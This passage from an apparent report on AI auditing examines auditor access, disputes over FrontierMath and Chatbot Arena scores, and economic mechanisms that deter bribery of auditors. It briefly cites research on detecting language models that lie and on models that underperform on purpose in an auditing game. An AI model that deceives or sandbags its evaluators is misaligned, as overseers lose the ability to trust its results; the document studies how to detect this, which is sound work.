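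More access to a model can help auditors detect false answers, because a consistent set of internal calculations is harder to fake than a single answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small models that sort inputs into two classes, then trained detectors to tell honest answers from substituted ones. Given one of each, detectors that saw only the answers would rank the substituted one as more suspicious 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, however many queries or how much computing power they had. Adding access to the model's raw scores and then its internal layers raised this to about 69% on average.

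These were small models, so the percentages may not apply to the systems a regulator would worry about. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector that catches known forms of cheating will catch new ones.

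Auditors rarely have the access these experiments suggest they need. Brundage and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access to a model's outputs from "white-box" access, which includes its internal calculations and weights (the numbers it learned in training). Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that external evaluators have not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, and suggests such work would take more than 20 business days.

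The Hugging Face investigation was narrowly limited, even though it concerned a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues write that three researchers spent six days on it, had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

Deeper access protects an honest auditor from being deceived by a dishonest developer, but it does nothing to stop an auditor from taking a bribe. An auditor who learns more also has more findings they could be paid to hide.

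### Conflicts of interest, selective reports, errors and bribes

An auditor has a conflict of interest if it would benefit from a particular result, whether or not this affects its work. A selective report contains true statements but omits results that would change the reader's view. An error is a false result that nobody intended. Bribery requires a payment in exchange for a distorted report. The best-known disputes in AI testing do not meet that definition, at least on the public evidence.

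OpenAI had an undisclosed interest in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2% for o3, against a previous best of 2.0%. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about OpenAI's role. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a widespread belief among them that the questions and answers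 would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

OpenAI funded the benchmark, and there is no evidence that it bought a false score. But a developer with access to the answers could inflate its score without the test's creators knowing, and readers could not allow for that while the arrangement was secret. Epoch AI can check for such inflation by comparing a model's performance on the set of 50 problems with its performance on the rest.

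The dispute over Chatbot Arena concerns selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by researchers at Cohere and several universities, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before its release. According to BetaKit, the study claims that large developers could test many versions and retract the scores of those that did badly. This can inflate a ranking even if every score is genuine. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves a score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

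The study also found that large developers received more data from users' votes. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports the study's estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models combined received 29.7%. LM Arena denied treating developers unfairly and said that the study contained factual errors. The study had not been peer-reviewed when these reports appeared, and Cohere has an interest of its own because it develops competing models.

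Honest auditors also make mistakes. In the first phase of Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the detection team wrongly flagged all three models that were not underperforming. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of "scheming", or secret misbehaviour by AI systems, because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Errors like these could produce a false fail as easily as a false pass, and a regulator who treated every wrong result as a sign of corruption would punish many honest auditors.

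The case closest to the sale of false certificates involves general security compliance rather than AI safety. Delve, a start-up, sold software that helps companies obtain certificates such as SOC 2, a widely used report on security controls. In *Delve* (2026), an anonymous group of former customers calling itself DeepDelver accused the company of faking evidence and using "certification mills that rubber stamp reports". The group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Inc. reports that Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to other providers.

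Nearly identical wording alone would not prove that nobody did the tests, because a template can describe real work. Evidence that auditors reached their conclusions before examining anything would be stronger. If the allegations are true, a customer who knew that nobody would do the tests was paying for a false report. A customer who thought it was buying a real audit was a victim of fraud, though IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that such a customer could still face liability for relying on the certificate.

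Conflicts of interest also exist in current AI safety evaluations. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators to work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that their press releases did not address the potential conflict. METR does not take direct payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them.

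Such a relationship can influence a report even if no one pays a bribe. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face hack. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

None of these cases is a proven bribe, but a successful bribe would be hard to tell apart from them. If an outside party paid an individual employee, the payment might never appear in the developer's or the auditor's accounts.

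### Paying experts for accuracy

A regulator could reward accurate reports instead of looking for payments, as in the model of bribed experts mentioned earlier, *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*. The paper's main example is a city deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. The city asks several experts how likely a severe flood is within five years and sets its spending based on their answers. Once it knows whether the flood came, it pays them from a fixed budget according to their accuracy. A construction company that profits from the spending can secretly promise some of the experts a share of it.

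The city pays the experts using a "strictly proper scoring rule", under which an expert with no other interest earns the most on average by reporting honestly. In the paper's example, with 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, an expert who reports a 90% chance of a flood gets about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it does not.

These rewards barely punish a very small lie. Under the rule in the example, halving the size of a lie cuts its expected cost to a quarter, but only halves its effect on the city's spending. An expert who has a personal stake in the spending can therefore always gain from a small enough lie. The paper's first theorem generalises this result. If experts have stakes of their own, no finite budget can guarantee the right decision, unless the decision ignores what they report. When the stakes are small, there are always some beliefs for which the decision will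 be wrong by at least roughly

(1/16) × (γ/β) × Δ

where γ is the experts' total stake per dollar of spending, β is the budget for paying them and Δ measures how sharply the right decision changes with their beliefs. Doubling the budget halves this minimum error but never eliminates it.

A large enough budget can still deter a briber. The paper's "adaptive-payment mechanism" would do this by making small lies most expensive where they would change the decision most. Suppose spending rises steadily as a single expert's estimate goes from 40% to 60%, and stays constant outside that range. Under the paper's formula, a small lie then costs the expert six times as much inside the range as outside it.

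In the flood example, the city's spending rises evenly from $30 million to $130 million as the experts' average estimate rises, and the construction company earns 5% of that spending. By the paper's calculation, a budget of $100 million would be enough to prevent bribes with one expert, $5 million with 20 experts and $1 million with 100.

Suppose there are 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, and the company offers a bribe of 1% of the spending, divided among the experts. Their best response to the bribe would raise the spending by $3 million, which would earn the company $150,000. But the bribe would cost at least $300,000, so the company would lose money. With only one expert and the same budget, the same bribe could raise the spending by $60 million and earn the company $3 million, at a cost of no more than $1.3 million.

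A safety certificate does not fit this model well because it is a yes-or-no decision. The city changes its spending gradually, but a tiny change in an auditor's report can turn a fail into a pass. The paper shows that when experts have stakes of their own, a decision with a jump of size d must be wrong by at least d/16 for some beliefs, whatever the budget. If the decision is the probability of granting a certificate, the jump is from 0 to 1 and the minimum error is about 6 percentage points. The paper's conditions for preventing bribes also imply that no finite budget is enough to prevent them when the decision jumps.

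The guarantee also depends on the briber having to pay bribes on spending that would have happened anyway. In the flood example, the company's bribe is a share of all the spending, including the $30 million that the city would spend even if every expert ruled out a flood. But someone who wants a false certificate can promise to pay only if the auditor issues it. A regulator could get closer to the flood example by replacing the certificate with a limit on the number of users that rose gradually with the auditors' confidence in the AI model. The limit would have to start above zero, though, so some people could use an AI model that every auditor thought was dangerous.

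The regulator would also have to learn later whether each auditor was right. The city finds out whether a flood came, regardless of how much it spent on barriers. But a regulator that refuses a certificate may never learn how the model would have behaved after release, and serious harm from a certified model might take years to appear.

In the model, hiring more auditors lowers the budget needed, but the paper notes that it also gives each auditor less reason to investigate carefully. In the flood example, 100 experts sharing $1 million would receive at most $10,000 each on average. An AI auditor might need more than that just to run the tests.

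## Rewarding auditors enough to refuse a bribe

A regulator can also try to outbid the briber by paying auditors a reward whenever they produce evidence that a model should fail. In 1986, Tirole studied how such rewards can prevent collusion, and he and Laffont used the idea in a 1991 theory of regulatory capture. Their models have a principal who makes the rules, a supervisor who gathers information and an agent who wants to hide some of it. In AI regulation, these would be the regulator, the auditor and the developer. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) sets out a simple version of the argument that Tirole published in 1992.

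### The smallest reward that works

In this version, the agent's costs are either low or high. In the earlier safety programme, a regulator without an auditor must pay each developer $60 million if it wants all of them to do the full work. That is what the work costs a high-cost developer, but a low-cost developer spends only $20 million.

The auditor sometimes finds proof that a developer's costs are low. The proof is hard information, so the auditor can hide it but not forge it. If the regulator sees the proof, it pays the developer 20 instead of 60, so the developer would pay up to 40 to keep the proof hidden.

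A side payment usually loses some of its value on the way, because the payer has to disguise it. Let k be the share of its value that reaches the auditor. If k is 0.5, a bribe of 40 is worth 20 to the auditor. The auditor has limited liability, so the regulator cannot rely on fines, but it can offer a reward of 20 for the proof. The developer then cannot afford any bribe that would leave the auditor better off. In general, the condition is

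reward ≥ k × stake

The regulator pays no reward to an auditor who reports finding nothing. If that report is true, the auditor has no findings that anyone would pay to hide.

When the auditor hands over the proof, the regulator pays 20 to the developer and 20 to the auditor, which is 20 less in total than it would have paid without an audit. Each time, it saves (1 − k) × stake. This is why Tirole finds that even a corruptible auditor is worth using if k is below 1 and the auditor costs nothing beyond the reward.

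Tirole's model has only one briber, but it extends easily to outside parties because an auditor will compare the reward with everything it could receive for hiding the evidence. The regulator therefore has to base the reward on the joint stake, which is 100 in the certificate example (40 for the developer and 60 for the outside party). With k at 0.5, the reward has to be 50, compared with 20 if only the developer could bribe the auditor.

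The regulator pays only when an auditor produces evidence. Suppose 20% of models should fail and the auditor finds the evidence half the time. One audit in ten earns the reward, so the regulator expects to pay 5 per audit, compared with 2 if it ignored the outside party. Each additional 10 in outside stakes would add 0.5. Another one in ten audited models is unsafe but passes because an honest auditor finds no evidence against it, and the reward does not prevent this.

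Outside stakes also weaken Tirole's conclusion that the auditor is always worth using. In the cost example, the developer gains from a lie exactly what the regulator loses, so k times that amount is always less than the regulator's saving. An outside party's gain has no such link to the regulator's loss. With a certificate, the regulator has to compare the reward of 50 with the harm an unsafe model would do.

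An auditor could also take a bribe not to look for evidence. Before testing an average model, the auditor expects to earn 5 in rewards. A developer that privately knew its model was unsafe might offer 11 to have the most revealing tests skipped, and 5.5 of that would reach the auditor. An auditor who understood why the developer was offering the money would refuse, because it would have an even chance of earning 50 by running the tests. A less suspicious auditor might accept.

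### How much of a bribe reaches the auditor

The value of k depends partly on the auditor's conscience. *The Cost of Corruption in Procurement and Public Purchase* (Auriol, 2004) gives each official a discount rate δ for illegal income, so that a dollar of bribes is worth 1/(1 + δ) dollars of salary to the official. An official with δ = 1 values a dollar of bribes at 50 cents, and one with δ = 0 values it at a full dollar.

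It also depends on how the bribe is paid. An auditor may have little use for discounted computing, but an investor who funded the auditor's firm on generous terms could deliver nearly the full value. If k were 0.5 for the developer and 0.9 for the outside party in the certificate example, the reward would have to be 20 + 54 = 74. If the developer could also send its share through the outside party, for example by overpaying it for computing, the reward would have to be 90.

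Large stakes make these rewards very expensive. If the joint stake in a leading AI model were $1 billion, the formula with k at 0.5 would require a $500 million reward for a single piece of evidence. *Corruption, regulation, and investment incentives* (De Chiara and Manna, 2022) notes that governments make little use of such schemes, and that some scholars consider them infeasible because the payments are so large.

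### When an auditor can invent evidence

Test results are often easier to falsify than Tirole's model assumes. Baliga cites Melville Dalton's 1959 study of an industrial plant, where the solution in a series of vats was about three times the ideal strength. The plant's chemists sampled it every day and reported that it met the laboratory standard.

If the auditor's information is soft, rewarding evidence of low costs also rewards inventing it. Baliga solves this by having the auditor and the developer report separately and at the same time. In the cost example, if both say that the auditor found low costs, the regulator pays each of them 20. If both say that the auditor found nothing, the regulator pays the developer 60 and the auditor nothing. If their reports differ, the regulator pays neither. An auditor who invents evidence earns nothing unless the developer confirms it, and the developer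 has no reason to. When the evidence is real, the auditor still won't hide it for any bribe the developer can afford. Baliga proves that the regulator's expected costs are the same as with hard information.

The proof assumes that the developer knows what the auditor found and can refuse the work without a loss. A developer that has already trained a model and needs a certificate would lose by refusing. Suppose the regulator issues the certificate only if the developer and the auditor both report a pass, the auditor earns its 50 only if both report a fail, and neither earns anything if they disagree. The auditor gets nothing when a safe model passes, so it loses nothing by falsely reporting a failure. A rival developer could therefore cheaply bribe the auditor to do so, causing a damaging dispute.

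To prevent this, the regulator would have to pay for agreed passes as well. If the rival's stake is 30 and k is 0.5, the regulator has to pay the auditor 15 for an agreed pass and 65 for an agreed fail, so that the auditor still gives up 50 by hiding a real failure. Because nine audits in ten should end in a pass, the expected payment rises from 5 to 20 per audit.

A developer might even help invent a failure. Suppose k is 0.7, so that the original scheme has to pay 70 for an agreed fail. The auditor could keep 5 and secretly give the developer 65. If this payment also loses 30% of its value, it is worth 45.5 to the developer, more than the 40 it would gain from a certificate. In a model with one briber, this fraud would be unprofitable because the reward is never larger than the developer's own stake.

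Sometimes there is no bribe for an auditor's reward to exceed. The master's thesis *Soft regulatory capture* (Pflüger, 2020) describes a theory by Per Agrell and Axel Gautier in which a regulatory agency passes on information that the firm itself produced, without any secret agreement. AI auditors who rely on material from the developer are in a similar position. A reward would change their reports only if it made running their own tests worth the expense.

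### Auditors of unknown honesty

In practice, a regulator can't tell which auditors are honest, so it has to offer the same reward to all of them, including those who would refuse a bribe without it. Auriol cites work by Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, and by Roland Strausz, showing that paying enough to deter the most dishonest auditors is then too expensive, so some collusion remains.

De Chiara and Manna calculate when a regulator should stop paying officials to refuse bribes. In their model, a firm develops a product, and an official may find conclusive evidence of how harmful it is. The official gets the full value of any bribe, so a reward must equal the firm's whole profit to prevent bribery. Raising each dollar of public money for the reward wastes a further λ dollars, for instance through distortions caused by taxes.

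Suppose an unsafe product would earn the firm 100 and λ is 0.3, so each reward of 100 wastes 30. If half of officials are honest, the reward changes the outcome only half the time, so it is worth paying only if the product's harm exceeds its profit by at least 60. If nine in ten are honest, the harm must exceed the profit by at least 300. These figures apply when a corrupt official would keep the entire gain from the bribe. If the firm would keep some of it, the prospect of bribery would also encourage the firm to develop harmful products, which usually strengthens the case for paying the reward.

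Tolerating some bribery can thus be optimal when most auditors are honest, public money is costly to raise and a false report does limited harm. The last condition is unlikely to hold for the AI systems that worry regulators most, because the harm they could do is much larger than their developers' profits.

### A future job as the bribe

A secret promise of money is hard to enforce, a problem that a job offer can avoid. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that deals with a long series of experts employed by a regulator. Each expert makes one report and then looks for another job. If the firm promises a bribe for leniency, it has no reason to pay once it has the report, because later experts won't learn that it broke its promise. If it pays in advance, the expert has no reason to be lenient.

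Everyone can see whom the firm hires. If it gives good jobs to lenient experts, their successors learn that leniency leads to good jobs, and the firm has to keep hiring lenient experts to preserve that belief. The firm can also defend a job offer in court as a reward for skill. In the model, nobody can enforce a side contract. Where colluders can enforce one, the firm may use either bribes or jobs, and stricter measures against bribes can make it switch to jobs, or vice versa.

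A firm will not overpay for a job candidate by more than continued leniency is worth to it. This limits the bonus that the regulator must pay for unfavourable evidence to

δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη) − c

where G is the firm's gain from a false report, q is the share of products that are unsafe, η is the chance that an expert cannot hide the evidence, c is the cost of hiding it when that is possible, and δ is the weight the firm gives to its next case relative to the current one. In one of the paper's examples, G is 20, q is 0.5, η is 0.8 and c is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the bonus has to be only about 2.3. It would rise to 8.5 if every expert could hide evidence. Both figures are well below the firm's stake of 20, because the promise of a job is credible only up to a point.

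This makes jobs a more suitable bribe for outside parties that often deal with auditors, such as a large cloud provider or an investor with stakes in many AI companies. A customer that cares about one model has no such reputation to protect, so it would need some other way to make its promise credible.

Studies of other professions give some support to the theory. De Chiara and Schwarz cite research that found US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Other inventors cited those patents less often, and the difference in the number granted was smaller when a recession made hiring less likely. But the prospect of a job can also encourage good work. Another study they cite found that the more accurate credit rating analysts at Moody's were more likely to move to the investment banks whose securities they had rated.

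A ban on all such moves would prevent this kind of bribery but waste the experts' knowledge. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, under which experts may join the industry only if they reported evidence against the firm. They warn that it works less well when the firm can influence the result, because the firm could spend too little on safety so that more experts would find problems and become available to hire. This warning applies to AI developers, who strongly influence how safe their models are. Like the disclosure rules discussed earlier, an AI version of the ban would have to cover investors and large customers.

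### Extortion and false failures

A reward for refusing bribes can also give an auditor a way to threaten honest developers. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) distinguishes bribery, where an inspector takes money for a report that helps the person inspected, from extortion, where the inspector demands money by threatening a report that harms them. In the paper's model, the inspector can hide evidence alone but needs the inspected person's help to forge it. For example, a police officer and a drunk driver could together substitute a clean blood sample.

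Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator pays a developer 10 if an auditor reports proof of careful safety work. If the auditor finds nothing conclusive, the two can forge the proof and share the 10. The regulator could prevent this by paying the auditor 10 for reporting an inconclusive result. But an auditor with genuine proof could then earn 10 by hiding it, and could threaten to do so unless the careful developer paid.

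The regulator could instead pay the developer 10 for inconclusive results too, which would remove the reason for bribes and threats. However, a careless developer whom the auditor failed to catch would also receive 10. If the regulator tolerates the forgery, a developer with inconclusive results might pay a bribe of 5 and keep only 5. The regulator pays 10 either way, but developers have more reason to be careful when forged proof requires a bribe, because genuine proof is then worth more to them.

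Khalil and colleagues prove that the best contract in their model tolerates this bribery if the inspector is accurate enough and can keep a share of the money. It never tolerates extortion, which harms people who did the work. The argument for tolerance fails if an outside party pays the bribe of 5 on the developer's behalf, because the developer then keeps the full 10 and loses nothing by having only forged proof.

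The rule for approving a product also affects which kind of corruption is possible. De Chiara and Manna compare lenient authorization, where a firm may sell its product unless an official finds proof that it is harmful, with strict authorization, where the firm needs proof that it is safe. An official can take a bribe to stay silent about a harmful product under the lenient rule, or threaten to hide the proof that a product is safe under the strict one. The certificate example uses a lenient rule, because an unsafe model passes when the auditor finds nothing.

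If every official is corrupt and the regulator pays no rewards, the lenient rule lets every harmful product through, while the strict rule lets none through because nobody in the model can forge proof of safety. Extortion only transfers profit from the firm to the official. It may even help society, because a firm that expects to share its profit invests less in new products, and it might otherwise invest too much because it ignores the harm they do. In one of the paper's examples, a product earns 5 and can do harm of up to 6. The lenient rule is always better there if officials are honest. If they are all corrupt, the strict rule is better when they can find conclusive evidence at least 66% of the time.

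Appeals can limit extortion under the strict rule. Suppose a certificate is worth 40 to the developer of a safe model, and the developer and auditor have equal bargaining power. By the paper's formula, the auditor could extract 20 if the developer could not appeal, and 10 if appeals succeeded half the time. An auditor who knew that the outside party would also gain 60 might extract 25 from the two together, even with appeals.

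Auriol likewise finds that extortion does less damage than collusion in government purchasing. An extorted supplier pays out of its own profit, whereas a supplier that wins a contract with a bribe may not be the cheapest. As officials become more corruptible, the policy Auriol finds best moves towards a system that permits extortion. This seems to contradict Khalil and colleagues, but their model differs in that extortion discourages work the principal wants done.

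Their assumption fits AI safety better if a developer's main choice is how carefully to test and repair its models. The advantage of strict authorization also depends on proof of safety that nobody can forge. But the evidence that an AI model is safe is often a record of tests that found nothing wrong, which a developer and auditor could falsify together. A strict rule could then expose a regulator to bribery as well as extortion.

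### Bounties and vigilant incentives for AI auditors

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) directly modelled payments to AI auditors. They started from Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market of private regulators, who do the work of auditors, and asked which payments would lead these regulators to invest in good tests. The model has 50 auditors and 50 developers, who gradually learn to copy their more successful peers.

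Each auditor chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time in the main example, while a low-quality auditor never does. The high-quality auditor earns 1 less because good staff and tools are expensive. Developers see the auditors' choice and then race each other to bring a new AI system to market. Skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of disaster. An auditor that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Developers can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they face a high-quality auditor.

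The government can pay a "bounty" when an auditor catches an unsafe developer. Or it can offer "vigilant" incentives, under which it pays every auditor but takes the money back from one that misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With a payment of 1.2 per developer, the model's formulas give these earnings for auditors:

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty: high-quality auditor | Bounty: low-quality auditor | Vigilant: high-quality auditor | Vigilant: low-quality auditor |
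|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains the main result. Developers behave safely when they see a high-quality auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. In the simulations, auditors therefore learn not to invest in quality, and developers behave as if there were no auditors. Under vigilant incentives, the high-quality auditor keeps its payment because nothing unsafe gets past it. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of quality, which is 1.

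Vigilant incentives lead many auditors to become high-quality when competition makes developers unsafe even though society would prefer them to be safe. But if developers become safe regardless of who audits them, a low-quality auditor earns more than a high-quality one, as the first row shows. Auditors then cut their investment, and unsafe behaviour can return.

Bova and colleagues also found that overly generous payments keep auditors investing even where society would prefer developers to take a risk and move faster. A detection rate of about 60% came closest to matching developers' choices to society's preferences. A government that regulated developers directly with the same detection rate would eliminate more unsafe behaviour but unnecessarily slow many more developers. This concern largely disappears if an AI disaster would do enough harm to people outside the industry, such as 20%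 of the benefits of having the technology sooner.

These results come from a simplified model with assumed values, not from data on real auditors. They also depend on the government discovering what auditors miss, which requires the government to monitor AI systems independently.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model capture, and that developers' rewards to auditors might outweigh the government's incentives. They suggest that a developer would find it hard to collude with most of the auditors in a large market. But in their main example, the payment would give little protection against a bribe. An auditor who hid a failure would lose at most 1.2, even if the government always found out. With k at 0.5, a bribe of slightly more than 2.4 would outweigh that loss. By comparison, the prize for winning the race is worth 100 for each period that safe development would take.

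Tirole's reward is large enough to compete with a bribe, but it is a kind of bounty, so it has the weakness that Bova and colleagues identify. In the certificate example, the auditor expects to earn 5 per audit because 20% of models should fail. If audits persuaded developers to repair their models first and only 2% should fail, the expected reward would drop to 0.5. The regulator would then have to fund careful testing another way. It would also have to keep offering 50 for evidence of a failure, because the remaining unsafe developers and their backers would gain just as much from a false certificate.

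## Secret payments and second auditors that make a side deal hard to agree

The rewards described so far work by matching whatever a briber could offer. A regulator may be able to pay less if it makes it harder for the briber and the auditor to agree on a price. The examples below assume that the auditor receives the full value of any bribe.

### Why a side deal can fail

If a false report is worth more to the developer than the auditor would lose by lying, and both sides know both amounts, they can agree on a bribe. If one side has private information about either amount, they may fail to agree.

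Suppose lying costs an auditor 10, and a false report is worth either 20 or 90 to the developer, with equal odds. Only the developer knows which. If the auditor asks for a bribe of 20, the developer always accepts and she makes 10. If she asks for 90, the developer accepts half the time and she makes 40 on average. She therefore asks for 90, and a developer who would gain only 20 refuses, even though a bribe of 15 would have left them both better off.

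Laffont and Martimort brought this friction into the theory of collusion in 1997. In their models, a go-between with no stake in the outcome designs the side contract. If a scheme prevents collusion even under the best contract the go-between could write, it will also prevent collusion when the parties bargain between themselves.

In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) applied the idea to a supervisor whose information is soft, and found that he is useful only if he knows something about the agent's costs but not everything. If he knows the costs exactly, the two have nothing to bargain over and act like a single firm, so the principal learns nothing new from his reports. In AI, this would mean that deeper access to a developer could make an auditor's soft reports less reliable, because the two would have fewer secrets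 from each other.

### Pay that only the auditor knows

A regulator can also create the secret itself, as von Negenborn and Pollrich showed in *Sweet Lemons* (2018). In their mechanism, the regulator randomises the payments to both parties and tells only the auditor the result.

Suppose a false certificate is worth 55 to a developer. Under the reward rule in the previous section, the regulator would have to pay 55 for evidence of a failure. Instead, it tosses a coin before the audit and tells only the auditor the result. After heads, evidence of a failure earns the auditor 20, and the regulator pays the developer 35 in compensation. After tails, the evidence earns the auditor 60, and the developer pays a charge of 35.

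| Coin | Auditor's loss from hiding evidence | Developer's gain if she hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 20 | 55 − 35 = 20 |
| Tails | 60 | 55 + 35 = 90 |

If the developer offers between 20 and 60, the auditor accepts only after heads, when her silence is worth 20 to the developer. If it offers 60, she accepts either way, but her silence is worth only 55 on average. No bribe is therefore profitable, and the auditor's average reward is 40. If the developer could see the coin, the regulator would need rewards of 20 and 90 to prevent bribery, which average 55.

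The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market, where a low price attracts only the owners of bad cars. Here, a low bribe attracts only an auditor who saw heads. More elaborate deals do not help the developer. Von Negenborn and Pollrich cite a 1984 result by Samuelson that if simple price offers from the uninformed side, here the developer, produce no trade, no other procedure will.

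Von Negenborn and Pollrich's full mechanism covers auditors who could report any of several findings. The regulator picks one finding at random as the "bonus state" and tells only the auditor which one it is. If the developer and the auditor both report that finding, the auditor earns a bonus and the developer pays a penalty. If their reports differ, the regulator penalises both. The bonus must exceed the most the developer could gain by lying. Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that the regulator can then achieve anything it could have achieved by seeing the auditor's information directly, and that the auditor's pay averages zero. In contrast to Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' result, better-informed auditors are always more useful under this mechanism.

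For the average to be zero, auditors must sometimes lose money. If they can't lose money, the regulator can keep their average reward low by making the bonus rare, but the developer's penalty then has to grow. Suppose tails comes up one time in ten, and the auditor earns nothing after heads and 55 after tails. Her average reward is 5.5. To make bribery unprofitable, the regulator has to pay the developer 55 after heads and charge it 495 after tails. Von Negenborn and Pollrich write that it seems impossible to accommodate limited liability on both sides at once.

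### When an outside party adds to the bribe

Suppose a cloud provider also gains 10 from the false certificate, whether the coin lands heads or tails. In the original coin example, the developer and the provider then gain a combined 30 after heads and 100 after tails. An offer of 60 gains them 65 on average, so bribery is profitable again. An offer of slightly more than 20 also works, because the auditor accepts it after heads, when her silence is worth 30 to them.

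A regulator that knew about the provider could raise the rewards to 30 and 65, which average 47.5. But secrecy does not reduce the cost of deterring the provider. The scheme can offer a low reward after heads because the compensation of 35 removes most of the developer's motive. The regulator does not pay the provider, so it cannot vary the provider's motive in the same way.

Any reward below 10 would therefore let the provider, acting alone, buy the auditor's silence. In the cheaper version, where heads comes up nine times in ten and earns the auditor nothing, the provider could succeed 90% of the time by offering 1. For the certificate worth 40 to the developer and 60 to an outside party, secret payments could reduce the average reward from 100 towards 60, but not below it.

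This calculation uses invented figures and is not a result from *Sweet Lemons*, in which the go-between has no stake. Von Negenborn and Pollrich leave the case of a supervisor with her own stake to future research.

### A secret number for each side

Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) object in *Turning Bribes into Lemons* that earlier secret-pay designs need an auditor who observes the developer perfectly, a regulator who can choose among several equilibria, or participants with unlimited money. Their proposed design, modelled on poker, gives both sides a secret and never charges either of them.

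In their example, a property developer stands to make £10 million from a hotel, and an auditor may find hard evidence that the hotel would harm wildlife. A simple reward for the evidence would have to be slightly higher than the profit, say £10.1 million. Instead, the regulator gives the developer and the auditor each a secret random number between 0 and 1, and compares the numbers if the auditor produces the evidence. In the simplest version, either of them wins £10.1 million if half of their own number is at least as large as the other's number. One of the two wins half the time, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

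Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. A player with a number close to 1 expects almost £5.05 million from the comparison and refuses to settle for £5 million. Every other player then knows that anyone still willing to settle has a lower number than that, so his own chance of winning the comparison is better. The players with the highest remaining numbers therefore refuse too, and so on until nobody is willing to settle.

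A go-between who learned both numbers could defeat this version by arranging a bribe only when neither player would win. The final version replaces the fixed half with a random fraction that stays hidden until the comparison. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that this blocks every side contract, even one arranged by a go-between with unlimited funds. They also prove that any scheme that does this must cost at least half the stake if neither side can be made to pay.

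An outside party can still defeat the scheme, because the go-between must break even on average and has no stake of its own. An investor who would gain £1 million from the hotel could help fund a promise of £5.1 million each to the auditor and the developer. Both would accept, whatever their numbers were, and the £10.2 million total is less than the £11 million the hotel is worth to the three of them.

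The investor could also pay only the auditor. An auditor whose number is below about 0.1 expects less than £0.5 million from the comparison, so an offer of £0.5 million would succeed about one time in ten. The developer would not object, since it would get the hotel for free. Larger prizes would make such offers succeed less often, but some would still succeed unless even an auditor with a very low number expected at least £1 million.

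### Auditors whose pay the developer has to guess

A regulator may not need to prevent every bribe if it can make the underlying offence unprofitable. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) studies an agent who can commit a crime and then bribe a monitor to destroy the evidence. The regulator randomises the monitor's incentives, which the agent does not know.

Suppose a developer gains 10 by skipping safety work and loses 20 if an auditor reports it. The regulator discovers half of all false reports, and the auditor then loses her wage. If her wage is 20, lying costs her 10 on average, so she would need a bribe of at least 10, which is the developer's whole gain.

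The regulator could instead pay half its auditors 20 and the rest nothing, without telling developers which is which. A tiny bribe would then fail half the time, and the developer would lose 20 each time it failed. That is an average loss of 10, which cancels its gain of 10. A bribe of 10 would always work but leave no profit. The average wage falls from 20 to 10. Ortner and Chassang's formula gives an average of about 6.1 for the best mixture of wages between 0 and 20.

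This saving is smaller when an outside party also gains from the skipped work. If a supplier gained 4, the developer and the supplier could pay the auditor a bribe of 10 and still have 4 left between them. To deter them, the regulator would need to pay 70% of its auditors 28 each and the rest nothing, for an average of 19.6.

Secretly varying auditors' pay can also backfire. Suppose auditors differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and each knows only her own feelings. Varying their pay still helps if strong dislike is rarer than weak dislike. If strong dislike is more common, a uniform wage is better, because cutting some auditors' pay makes more of them willing to take bribes than raising others' pay deters.

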